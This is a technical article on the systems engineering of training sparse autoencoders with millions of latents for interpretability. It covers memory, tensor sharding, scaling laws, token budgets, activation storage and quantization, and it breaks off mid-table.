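# Training sparse autoencoders with millions of latents: storage, shuffling, sharding and kernels

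## Sparse autoencoders and why training large ones is a systems problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on the internal state of another network, usually a language model. It rewrites that state, a dense list of a few thousand numbers, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by breaking its computation into parts. They appeal to researchers because many of the learned directions match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security hole in a piece of code. The largest published SAEs have tens of millions of hidden units, far too many to fit on one accelerator (a GPU or TPU).

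### What there is to decompose

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of d numbers called an activation vector. The largest SAEs use vectors from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

The obvious way to interpret such a vector would be one number at a time, and it mostly fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their suggested cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The directions then overlap a little, which does limited harm so long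 as few features are present at once. On this view an activation vector x should break down as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, b is a constant offset, and nearly all of the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are zero for any given token. There are more directions than coordinates, so finding the coefficients means recovering a long vector from a short one. Only the sparsity makes that possible.

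Statisticians had algorithms for this problem, known as dictionary learning, long before language models. Bricken and colleagues tried several and settled on the SAE, a cruder approximation, for two reasons. They worried that the classic methods were too strong and might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. The SAE also scales easily to very large datasets.

Anthropic's papers call the hidden units of an SAE "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's release of several hundred SAEs, calls them "latents" and keeps "feature" for the concept that the language model supposedly represents. The second usage is safer because a latent may not match any concept.

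### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE with n latents has two weight matrices. The encoder $W_{enc}$ has n rows of d numbers, and the decoder $W_{dec}$ has n columns of d numbers. For an activation vector x the SAE computes

$$\pi = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad z = \sigma(\pi), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The n numbers in π are the pre-activations. Each one measures how strongly x points along one latent's encoder direction. The function σ is the sparsity rule, which sets most of them to zero. The survivors, z, say how much of each latent's decoder direction to add into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. (Some versions subtract the decoder bias from x before encoding, which changes little.) Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

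$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2,$$

and authors often report this error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. The normalized figure goes by the name of fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. The number n is the dictionary width. Because n exceeds d, an SAE without a sparsity rule could copy its input perfectly and reveal nothing, so the choice of σ matters a good deal. Three rules dominate the large-scale work.

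The oldest combines a ReLU, which zeroes negative pre-activations, with an L1 penalty that charges for the total size of the latents:

$$z_i = \max(0, \pi_i), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \lambda \sum_i z_i\, \lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert_2.$$

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this form on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The factor $\lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert_2$ is the length of the latent's decoder column. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking $z_i$ and lengthening the column to compensate.

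TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations of each token and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no penalty:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{rec}.$$

OpenAI's Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it for GPT-4.

JumpReLU zeroes every pre-activation below a threshold $\theta_i$, which training learns separately for each latent, and charges directly for the number of latents that survive:

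$$z_i = \pi_i\, H(\pi_i - \theta_i), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where H is 1 for positive arguments and 0 otherwise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced it for SAEs, and DeepMind's release uses it throughout.

$\lVert z \rVert_0$, or L0, is the number of latents active on a token. Under TopK it equals k for every token, except in the occasional case where one of the top k values is negative. Under the other two rules it varies by token, so authors report an average. L0 is much smaller than n. Templeton and colleagues report an average below 300 for their largest SAE, or fewer than one latent in 100,000.

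Such extreme sparsity can leave some latents permanently inactive, because a latent that never fires receives no gradient from the reconstruction error. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both count a latent as dead if it has not fired over 10 million tokens. Dead latents take up memory and computation without contributing to the reconstruction.

Each training step computes the loss and its gradient on a batch of activation vectors, then slightly adjusts the weights. The token budget is the total number of vectors used to train an SAE, one per token. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, or about 305,000 steps at 131,072 tokens per batch.

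### A wide, shallow network with heavy inputs

Everything described so far would fit in a page of code. But engineers built most of today's training software for language models, and an SAE is a different kind of workload.

The most obvious difference between a language model and an SAE is depth. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, sends each token through 32 layers, each with several weight matrices. An SAE multiplies by one wide matrix, applies the sparsity rule, and multiplies by another, so a training step is quick. Lieberum and colleagues used eight TPUv3 chips to train an SAE with 131,000 latents, and each batch of 4,096 activation vectors took 45 milliseconds, or about 91,000 vectors per second.

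A language model takes one integer per token as input, while an SAE takes a vector of d numbers. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024), which presents 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, reports that a token of text takes 2 bytes and its activation vector about 8,000, a factor of 4,096. It says that this size difference, combined with the short training steps, soon makes data loading the main bottleneck. A team must also run the language model over billions of tokens to produce the vectors, and then either store them or use them at once.

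"Short" applies to the dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents that He and colleagues trained, but the work per token grows in proportion to n. At 16 million latents and d = 4,096, the encoder alone needs about 69 billion multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter language model. A dictionary of that size takes too much computation to sit idle waiting for data. The main difficulties are memory and traffic between devices, though supplying the data is still a problem because the vectors are as large as before.

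### The memory arithmetic

Sparse autoencoders grew quickly. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues decomposed a one-layer transformer with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reached 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, although about 65% of them were dead at the end of training. Two weeks later OpenAI published its dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts may take billions or trillions of latents.

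An example close to the GPT-4 run shows what these counts mean for hardware. It uses d = 4,096, n = 2²⁴ (16.8 million) and a batch of 2¹⁷ (131,072) tokens, the batch size in most of OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, so d here is the width of Llama-3.1-8B. A wider model would raise the parameter figures proportionally but not change the pre-activation figure.

Each of the two matrices holds n × d = 2³⁶ numbers, so the SAE has 2³⁷, or 137 billion, parameters. The biases add only 17 million. Training also needs a gradient for every parameter. Adam, the optimizer that all three laboratories have used for SAEs, stores two more numbers per parameter, called moments, which are running averages of the gradient and of its square. Training also needs temporary arrays while each batch is being processed.

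| Array | Count of numbers | Bytes each | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder weights | 2³⁷ | 4 | 512 GiB |
| Gradients | 2³⁷ | 4 | 512 GiB |
| Adam's two moments | 2³⁸ | 4 | 1 TiB |
| Pre-activations for one batch | 2⁴¹ | 2 | 4 TiB |
| Activation vectors for one batch | 2²⁹ | 2 | 1 GiB |

A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes and a TiB is 1,024 GiB, about 1.1 trillion bytes. The weights, gradients and moments take up 2 TiB. Gao and colleagues also keep a smoothed running average of the weights in all their experiments, which would add another 512 GiB. The pre-activations of a single batch take up twice as much space as the weights and optimizer state together. With k = 128, TopK keeps one pre-activation in every 131,072 and sets the rest to zero.

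A team can reduce the memory needed by processing the batch in pieces and adding up the gradients, so that it never holds the full 4 TiB at once. It can also use 16-bit numbers in more places, as He and colleagues did for all their activations and computations. But these savings don't bring the total near the capacity of one device. An accelerator with 80 GB of memory, such as the larger version of NVIDIA's A100, would hold about one twenty-seventh of the weights, gradients and moments. With the pre-activations included, the example would need 83 such devices, before counting anything else that must be stored.

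By the same accounting, the widest dictionary of 2023 needed 2 GiB. It had 134 million parameters, because the vectors it decomposed had only 512 entries. The example is 1,024 times larger. Plenty of SAE research still uses dictionaries that fit easily in one device's memory. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) covers widths from 16,000 to 524,000 latents on Google's Gemma-2-2B (d = 2,304), with batches of 4,096. Its widest dictionary would need about 36 GiB for weights, gradients and moments, and 4 GiB for pre-activations. That fits on a single 80 GB accelerator, so a team working at this size can ignore much of what a 16-million-latent run requires.

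### Dividing the work among devices

When one accelerator is too small or too slow, engineers divide the job, and for SAEs two ways of doing so matter most.

Under data parallelism, every device holds a complete copy of the weights and computes a gradient from a different part of the batch. The devices must add their gradients together before updating the weights, or the copies would diverge. Under tensor sharding, also known as tensor parallelism, each device holds a different slice of the weights, and all devices process the same vectors. For an SAE, the natural slice is a group of latents. With four devices, each holds a quarter of the encoder's rows and the matching quarter of the decoder's columns.

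Both schemes depend on collective operations, in which all the devices exchange data at once. NVIDIA's *Operations*, a reference page for its communication library, defines the two that SAE training uses most. In an all-reduce, every device starts with an array of the same length and ends with the elementwise sum of all the arrays. In an all-gather, every device starts with its own piece and ends with all the pieces, joined in order. For example, if one device holds (1, 2) and another holds (10, 20), both end with (11, 22) after an all-reduce, or (1, 2, 10, 20) after an all-gather.

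Both operations take time. For a large array, that time depends on the array's size and the speed of the links, and hardly at all on the number of devices, according to *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. A scheme that exchanges less data therefore spends less time communicating. Data parallelism exchanges the gradients, which are as large as the dictionary. In the example, it isn't even possible, because it requires every device to hold a complete copy of the weights, and none has enough memory.

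Tensor sharding suits the shape of an SAE well. Consider one vector x and a dictionary cut into G slices, one per device. To compute the pre-activations of its own latents, a device needs only x and its own rows of the encoder, so the encoding step calls for no exchange as long as every device has x. The decoder then produces a sum over all latents, which splits into one partial sum per device:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{g=1}^{G} W_{dec}^{(g)}\, z^{(g)}.$$

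Each device computes its own term, a vector of d numbers, and an all-reduce adds the terms. The size of that exchange depends on the batch size and d, but not on n. The layout comes from *Megatron-LM* (2019), a system for training large transformers. A transformer's feed-forward blocks also consist of one matrix that widens the vector and one that narrows it. OpenAI and DeepMind both cite *Megatron-LM* for their SAEs.

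A team can combine the two schemes by cutting the dictionary into slices, assigning each slice to several devices, and splitting the batch among those devices. Gao and colleagues used both schemes for their 16-million-latent SAE, with 512 slices.

Under TopK, a device that holds one slice of the latents cannot determine which of its pre-activations are among the k largest overall without the values on the other devices, so Gao and colleagues had to add an all-gather to the forward pass. ReLU and JumpReLU do not need this exchange, because whether a latent fires depends only on its own pre-activation.

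## Choosing the number of latents and the token budget

A team training an SAE must first choose the number of latents and the number of activation vectors, or tokens, to train on. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so under a fixed compute budget, adding latents means training on fewer tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI both studied this tradeoff with scaling laws, which are formulas, usually power laws, that researchers fit to small runs and extrapolate to large ones.

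### What a training run costs

Multiplying an activation vector by a matrix of n × d numbers takes nd multiplications and about as many additions, or 2dn operations. A training step that treats every array as dense performs six products of this size per token. The encoder and decoder account for two of them in the forward pass. The backward pass adds four, for the gradients of the decoder weights, the latents, the encoder weights and the input vector. (The last of these matters only for SAEs that subtract a trained bias from the input before encoding.) For T tokens the total is therefore

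$$C \approx 12\,d\,n\,T.$$

Gao and colleagues imply the same count when they say that sparse kernels could in theory reduce computation by up to a factor of six, leaving only the encoder's forward product dense. Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind report that their 45-millisecond step used 50.8% of the hardware's peak speed, which also fits if the vectors came from Gemma 2 9B (d = 3,584). The formula then gives 2.3 × 10¹³ operations per batch, about 52% of what eight TPUv3 chips can do in that time at 123 trillion operations per second each.

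In the running example, with d = 4,096 and n = 2²⁴, each token takes 825 billion operations. Training on 40 billion tokens then takes 3.3 × 10²² operations if every product is dense. One A100 running at its peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second would need more than three years, and 512 of them at half that speed would need just under five days. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that their entire release of more than 400 SAEs used over 20% of the compute for training GPT-3. That is more than 6 × 10²² operations, or roughly two runs of the example.

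The formula leaves out the forward pass of the language model that produces the activations. That pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, which adds only 2% to the compute in the example. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents at the same d, though, producing each vector takes two and a half times as much compute as training on it, so a team working at that width has good reason to use its tokens more than once.

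### The lowest loss for a given amount of compute

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of short research notes, used a method from language-model training. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, varying the number of latents and training steps while holding the batch size, learning rate and other settings fixed. Runs with the same product of latents and steps use the same amount of compute, so the run with the lowest loss among them has the best split between latents and steps for that amount. Repeating this at several compute budgets gives a trend to extrapolate.

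The Anthropic team chose its training loss, the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, as the single number to minimize because it had no accepted measure of a dictionary's quality. Other weightings of the two terms gave qualitatively similar trends. The team warned that the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and "may break down at sufficient scale".

In another of the April notes, training half as many latents for twice as long, which takes the same compute, sometimes changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. This suggests that the loss alone is a weak guide to dividing compute between latents and training steps, since two dictionaries can have nearly the same loss even when one uses far fewer latents to describe each token.

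Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. Given the best split at each budget, loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, the latents somewhat faster. Each SAE saw its data only once and the batch size was constant, so steps are proportional to tokens. Write the two trends as

$$n \propto C^{a}, \qquad T \propto C^{b}.$$

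C is proportional to nT, so a + b = 1. The number of tokens per latent scales as $C^{1-2a}$, and because a is a little above one half, it falls slowly as the budget grows. Templeton and colleagues add that the trend may change at budgets larger than those they tested.

Anthropic trained SAEs with 1, 4 and 34 million latents. The only setting it attributes directly to the scaling law is the number of training steps for the 34-million run, which it chose to minimize loss for a fixed compute budget. It also used the law to narrow the range of learning rates to try. It doesn't say whether it chose the number of steps for the two smaller runs the same way. The widths are exact powers of two (2²⁰, 2²² and 2²⁵), so Anthropic can at most have used the law to choose their rough size. For safety and competitive reasons, it kept the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret and left the units off some plots. Its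 account of the scaling laws also contains no exponents, step counts or token totals, so nobody outside the company can work out how many tokens per latent its largest SAE received.

The closest public figure is the 200,000 training steps given as a reasonable default in the April notes. With a batch size of 4,096, that is 819 million tokens, or 6,250 per latent for the 131,072-latent dictionaries in the notes. Those dictionaries were trained on one-layer and four-layer models, so the figure is a weak guide to the Sonnet runs.

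The law also did not predict how many latents would be used, so a dictionary can have the lowest loss its budget allows even when most of its latents are dead. The share of dead latents was about 2% in the smallest Sonnet SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. From the smallest to the largest, the number of latents grew 32-fold, but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold.

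### Training to convergence instead

Gao and colleagues considered two targets for a training run. One is L(C), the lowest loss reachable with compute C. This follows Anthropic's method, except that TopK fixes the sparsity and the loss is only the squared error. On GPT-4 activations, L(C) also followed a power law, except for the smallest SAEs. Gao and colleagues still call this target "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders.

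Their objection is based on the different uses of language models and SAEs. A language model is used for its predictions, so a lower loss is worth having however it comes about. Nobody needs an SAE's reconstruction, because the original activation is already available. Researchers want the latents, and a wider dictionary can reconstruct better without having better latents. With k = 32, recording which latents fired takes about 362 bits in a dictionary of 2¹⁵ latents and about 650 bits in one of 2²⁴, not counting how strongly each fired. The wider dictionary passes more information about every token, so its error should be lower even if its latents are no better. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 reconstructs everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but reveals no structure.

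Choosing the width with the lowest error therefore tends to favor wider autoencoders. Anthropic's loss has much the same weakness, because its L1 term penalizes how strongly latents activate but not the total number of latents.

The other target is L(N), the loss at convergence for a dictionary of N latents (n in the notation used here). The team fixes the width and trains until the loss stops improving, to within some tolerance. This gives the best reconstruction the training method can reach at each width, regardless of compute. Training to convergence takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't determine which width to pick. Gao and colleagues would ideally train to a budget between the two targets.

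They measured how many tokens convergence takes:

$$T_{conv} \propto n^{0.6}\ \text{(GPT-2 small)}, \qquad T_{conv} \propto n^{0.65}\ \text{(GPT-4)}.$$

Under the GPT-4 fit, a dictionary with 16 times as many latents needs 16^0.65, or about 6, times as many tokens. Each token also takes 16 times as much compute to process, so total compute rises about 97-fold. The GPT-2 exponent gives 5.3 times the tokens and 84 times the compute. These exponents are rough because the number of tokens to convergence depends on the learning rate, which Gao and colleagues swept only coarsely. They also describe the individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4.

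The gain in reconstruction is modest by comparison. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the normalized error at convergence as a function of both width and sparsity:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The second term is the error that remains however many latents the SAE has. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need this term, but it improved the fit substantially, and unstructured noise in the activations might explain it. At k = 128, the formula gives an error of 0.277 for a million latents and 0.231 for 16 million, though the second figure is an extrapolation because the 16-million-latent SAE never converged. A 97-fold increase in compute thus reduces the error by about 17%, and the second term accounts for 0.177 of the remaining 0.231. The case for very wide dictionaries therefore rests more on the rare concepts they might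 contain than on reconstruction. Gao and colleagues also found that, with k held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents, and therefore more compute, to reach the same error.

Both exponents are below one, so the number of tokens per latent at convergence falls as the dictionary widens. Under the GPT-4 fit, each 16-fold increase in width multiplies it by 0.38. Gao and colleagues argue that this trend can't continue forever, because a latent gets its gradient from the tokens on which it fires, and the number of those tokens would approach zero. At some width, the number of tokens needed for convergence must start to grow almost in proportion to the number of latents.

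They don't say where the limit is. In the running example, with k = 128, a latent fires about 305,000 times on average over 40 billion tokens. Rare latents, which are the reason for building a wide dictionary, fire less often than this. But even a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens, close to the threshold for being counted as dead, would fire about 4,000 times. By this crude measure, 16 million latents is not obviously past the limit.

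### Newer evidence on latents and data

Anthropic's law assumes that every token is new. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) separated the number of distinct activations from the number of times the SAE trains on them. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 16,000 to 128,000 latents and budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens. Within each budget, they varied the number of distinct activations from 1/128 of the budget, repeated 128 times, to the full budget, seen once. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, here at 32.

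Quality rose quickly with pool size and then levelled off. At the largest budget, the smallest pool that came within half a percentage point of the best explained variance (one minus FVU) was 20 million activations for 16,000 latents, 40 million for 32,000, 80 million for 64,000 and 160 million for 128,000. That is about 1,200 distinct activations per latent at every width.

This proportional growth looks steeper than OpenAI's exponents but hardly corrects them, because OpenAI measured the total tokens needed to converge, whereas Koriagin and colleagues measured the distinct tokens needed when the total was fixed. Their pools also doubled in size from one test to the next, so the thresholds are uncertain by a factor of two, and the true exponent could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 1.33.

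Their results bear more directly on Anthropic's question of how to split a compute budget. In their grid, three pairs of runs had equal values of nT:

| Wider, shorter run | Explained variance | Narrower, longer run | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 latents, 640M tokens | 0.680 | 16,000 latents, 1.28B tokens | 0.653 |
| 64,000 latents, 640M tokens | 0.700 | 32,000 latents, 1.28B tokens | 0.681 |
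| 128,000 latents, 640M tokens | 0.711 | 64,000 latents, 1.28B tokens | 0.703 |

The wider dictionary won each time, by a margin that shrank from 2.7 points to 0.8 as the tokens per latent in the wider run fell from about 20,000 to 5,000. Somewhere below that, extra width should stop paying for itself. Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 96 runs. When every token is new, it becomes

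$$EV = 0.760 - 0.328\,n^{-0.486} - 0.440\,T^{-0.477},$$

where n appears to be in thousands of latents and T in millions of tokens, since those units reproduce the measured values. For a fixed product nT, the formula is highest at about 2,000 tokens per latent. The two exponents are almost equal, so that ratio barely changes with scale, unlike in Anthropic's law, where latents grow somewhat faster than tokens.

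At the running example's 16.8 million latents, the same calculation gives 36 billion tokens, close to the 40 billion that OpenAI used. The match may well be luck, because the calculation extrapolates the fit to a different language model and to a dictionary 128 times as wide as the widest in the data. The formula also overestimates explained variance for dictionaries trained on little data. For 128,000 latents and 128 million tokens it gives about 0.686, but the actual run reached 0.673. The best ratio is therefore probably higher than 2,000, perhaps several thousand. Since all of these comparisons hold k fixed and measure reconstruction, OpenAI's objection to L(C) applies fully to them.

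Repeating data only partly makes up for having too little of it. Koriagin and colleagues found that wider dictionaries tolerate less repetition, with each doubling of the width multiplying the fitted scale for useful repeats by about 0.69. A moderate number of passes seems harmless if the pool is large enough. OpenAI had already trained its ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens.

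A more basic question is what additional latents learn. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models SAE training as assigning latents to features. If every feature is a single direction, n latents are best used to cover the n most common features, so adding latents captures rarer ones. If feature frequencies also follow a power law, so does the loss, which would explain the trends that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

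But some features might occupy a curved surface with several dimensions, called a manifold. The simplest example is a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each responsible for a shorter arc. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with m latents falls as $m^{-\beta}$. When β is greater than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to n. When β is smaller, latents pile up on the common manifolds, and discoveries grow only as

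$$n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

In one simulation with a single manifold among ordinary features, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The loss follows a smooth power law whether or not a dictionary falls short in this way, so a team can't rule out the problem from a good fit.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. The best evidence against it comes from their own experiments on synthetic manifolds whose points varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction, which they consider more realistic. SAEs trained on these manifolds stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. Gemma Scope SAEs also contained few of the near-duplicate decoder directions that crowding on a manifold would produce. Still, a team that wants more concepts has to inspect the latents before increasing the width again.

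### Where the published budgets came from

OpenAI fitted the most detailed scaling laws but couldn't follow them for its largest SAE, which has 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues say they lacked the compute to train it to L(N), so they left it out of their convergence series. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,400 per latent. They don't explain why they stopped there, but available compute clearly set the upper limit.

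Of the three laboratories, only Anthropic explicitly used a scaling law to set the length of its largest training run. The law could only divide a compute budget between the number of latents and the number of training tokens, so Anthropic had to choose the budget first.

Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind trained their narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, those of intermediate width on 8 billion and their widest on 16 billion. They don't cite a scaling law to justify these budgets.

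| SAE | Latents | Tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, largest | 33.6 million | not given | unknown |
| Gao and colleagues, largest | 16.8 million | 40 billion | 2,400 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, widest | 1.05 million | 16 billion | 15,000 |
| Same release, half that width | 524,288 | 8 billion | 15,000 |
| Same release, middle width | 131,072 | 8 billion | 61,000 |
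| Same release, narrowest | 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 |

The widest dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the narrowest but was trained on only four times as many tokens. OpenAI's exponents imply 12 to 15 times as many. Those exponents come from other language models and a different sparsity rule, but if they hold even roughly for Gemma, either the narrow SAEs trained for much longer than they needed or the million-latent ones stopped early. The first seems more likely, because similar dictionaries from Koriagin and colleagues leveled off after so little data. Using the same 8 billion tokens for five different widths also looks like a practical choice, since all five can then train on one stored dataset.

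Large token budgets still made sense for DeepMind. The formula for training compute gives about 7 × 10²⁰ operations for a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B, one forty-sixth of what the running example needs when computed densely. DeepMind was also training dictionaries for other people to study, who benefit from better latents without having to do the training themselves.

Later projects have mostly stayed at these smaller widths. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept most of DeepMind's earlier training method and again stopped at about a million latents. Recent papers that compare SAE designs often train 65,536 latents. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used a billion tokens, or about 15,000 per latent, and *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) used 500 million, or about 7,600 per latent. In such comparisons, giving every design the same token budget matters more than finding the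 best budget.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite from Alibaba's Qwen team, instead sets the number of latents as a multiple of the activation vector's length. The multiple is 16 for most of its dictionaries and 64 for the widest. OpenAI's finding that larger language models need wider dictionaries offers some support for scaling width with the model, but not for any particular multiple.

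## Storing activations, regenerating them, and supplying them to the trainers

A team that has chosen a token budget can get that many activation vectors in two ways. It can run the language model over the text once, save the vectors to disk, and read them back whenever it trains an SAE. Or it can run the model alongside the SAE, use each vector soon after producing it, and then discard it. Saving the vectors requires disk space and fast reads, while regenerating them requires running the language model again for every training run. DeepMind saved its vectors, which took up about 20 PiB (a PiB is 1,024 TiB).

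### How much space the vectors take

For T tokens, vectors of d numbers and b bytes per number, the space needed is

$$S = T \times d \times b.$$

DeepMind trained most of its SAEs on 8 billion tokens and stored every number in 32 bits, or 4 bytes. For Gemma 2 9B, where d = 3,584, this gives

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes} \approx 104\ \text{TiB},$$

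and Lieberum and colleagues report about 100 TiB. That covers a single site in a single layer. They collected vectors from three sites per layer: the attention output, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream. If all three sites were as wide as the residual stream, the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would need about 18 PiB, close to the 17 PiB in the paper. The rest of the 20 PiB came from the runs on 16 billion tokens, the SAEs for Gemma 2 27B, and a reserve of spare tokens.

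The formula does not include the number of latents, so a suite of modest SAEs that covers every layer can need far more disk than one enormous SAE. In the running example, 40 billion vectors of 4,096 numbers would fill 596 TiB at 4 bytes per number. That is about 3% of what DeepMind saved, although the example's dictionary has 16 times as many latents as DeepMind's widest.

Most projects need much less than either. *Beyond Token Scale* saved activations for a billion tokens from one layer of Qwen3.5-9B. At 2 bytes per number and d = 4,096, that is about 7.5 TiB. The project then trained five kinds of SAE on the same data.

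### Why DeepMind kept its activations

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. If storage costs grow in proportion to time, one regeneration would cost as much as storing the data for somewhere between 100 days and nearly three years. They say the exact figures depend on the model and the infrastructure, but expect the relationship to hold in general.

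DeepMind's estimate probably doesn't hold for a team that rents its hardware. One pass of Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 256 hours on an A100 running at half its peak speed. If an A100 costs \$2 an hour and disk space costs \$20 per terabyte per month, regenerating the data costs about \$510, while keeping one site's 115 TB for ten days costs about \$760. At these prices, storage is about 15 times too expensive to match DeepMind's ratio. The estimate may well have been right for DeepMind, because Google runs its own data centers, and hard drives that a company owns can cost much less per byte than rented space. A forward pass in 32-bit precision would also run more slowly than the calculation assumes, which would make regeneration more expensive.

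Even at rental prices, storing activations can be cheaper than regenerating them if the team trains on the same data often enough. Ten days of storage costs about as much as one and a half regenerations, and DeepMind reused its data many times. Its release contains more than 400 SAEs, most of them in several versions with different sparsity, for a total of over 2,000, or about five versions each.

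On Gemma 2 9B, DeepMind trained SAEs of two widths at every site in every layer, one width on 4 billion tokens and the other on 8 billion. With five versions of each, running a separate forward pass for every SAE would have taken about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or roughly half that if each pass stopped at the layer it was needed for. Either figure exceeds the known minimum used for the release, about 6 × 10²² operations. This count also leaves out unreleased tuning runs.

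But a team can avoid most of those passes without storing anything, provided it trains all the SAEs together. One forward pass goes through every layer, so it could in principle supply every SAE at all 126 sites of Gemma 2 9B at once. Lieberum and colleagues say they would favor regeneration if they knew the exact hyperparameter combinations in advance, presumably because nobody would then need the vectors a second time. They would also favor it if disk space had a hard limit or they couldn't read from disk fast enough.

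They stored activations to avoid fixing their settings in advance. They found that varying the sparsity independently of other hyperparameters, and retraining SAEs at will, sped up their research. JumpReLU may have increased their need for this flexibility, although they don't make the connection. Its penalty coefficient λ affects L0 only indirectly, so a researcher has to train an SAE to find out how sparse it will be. With TopK, the researcher sets L0 directly and can more easily list all the runs beforehand.

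Later evidence suggests that DeepMind could have stored far less. Koriagin and colleagues found that SAEs gain little from new activations once the pool is large enough. They recommend storing the smallest adequate pool and replaying it for the rest of the token budget, which cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in their runs on Llama-3.1-8B. With 1.28 billion training tokens, SAEs with 16,000 latents did nearly as well on 153 GiB of stored activations as on the full 9.5 TiB.

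DeepMind's SAEs with 131,000 latents should explain about 0.4 percentage points less variance if trained on 320 million activations replayed 25 times instead of 8 billion new ones, according to a rough estimate from their fitted formula. Storage would fall from 104 TiB per site to 4 TiB. The saving is uncertain because the formula was fitted to Llama and the estimate applies it at six times the largest budget tested, but the estimate would have to be very wrong before DeepMind needed all 20 PiB.

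Replay helps less with very wide dictionaries. Koriagin and colleagues measured a ratio of about 1,200 distinct activations per latent. At that ratio, the running example would need about 20 billion distinct activations, which is half its token budget.

### Using fewer bytes per number

A simpler way to save space is to store each number less precisely. DeepMind's 104 TiB per site, stored at 32 bits per number, would shrink to 52 TiB at 16 bits and 26 TiB at 8 bits. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit float but fewer significant digits. If the forward pass produces bfloat16 vectors, storing them in that format takes half the space of a 32-bit file and loses no information.

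Otherwise, rounding changes the data. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, measured how this affects the SAE. Yeung took 32-bit activations for 20 million tokens from the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, converted them to a dozen or so compressed formats, and trained a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents on each version. Every run used the same starting weights and data order, so the runs differed only in the stored numbers.

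Yeung compared the 32-bit SAE with another SAE by counting how many of its latents had a close match, meaning a latent in the other SAE whose activations on the same tokens had a correlation above 0.9 with its own. The count leaves out latents that fire on fewer than one token in a thousand. When the SAE was retrained on identical data, every latent had a match. With a different random seed, only 23% did, which gives a baseline for ordinary variation between runs.

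| Training data | Bytes per token | Latents matched | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
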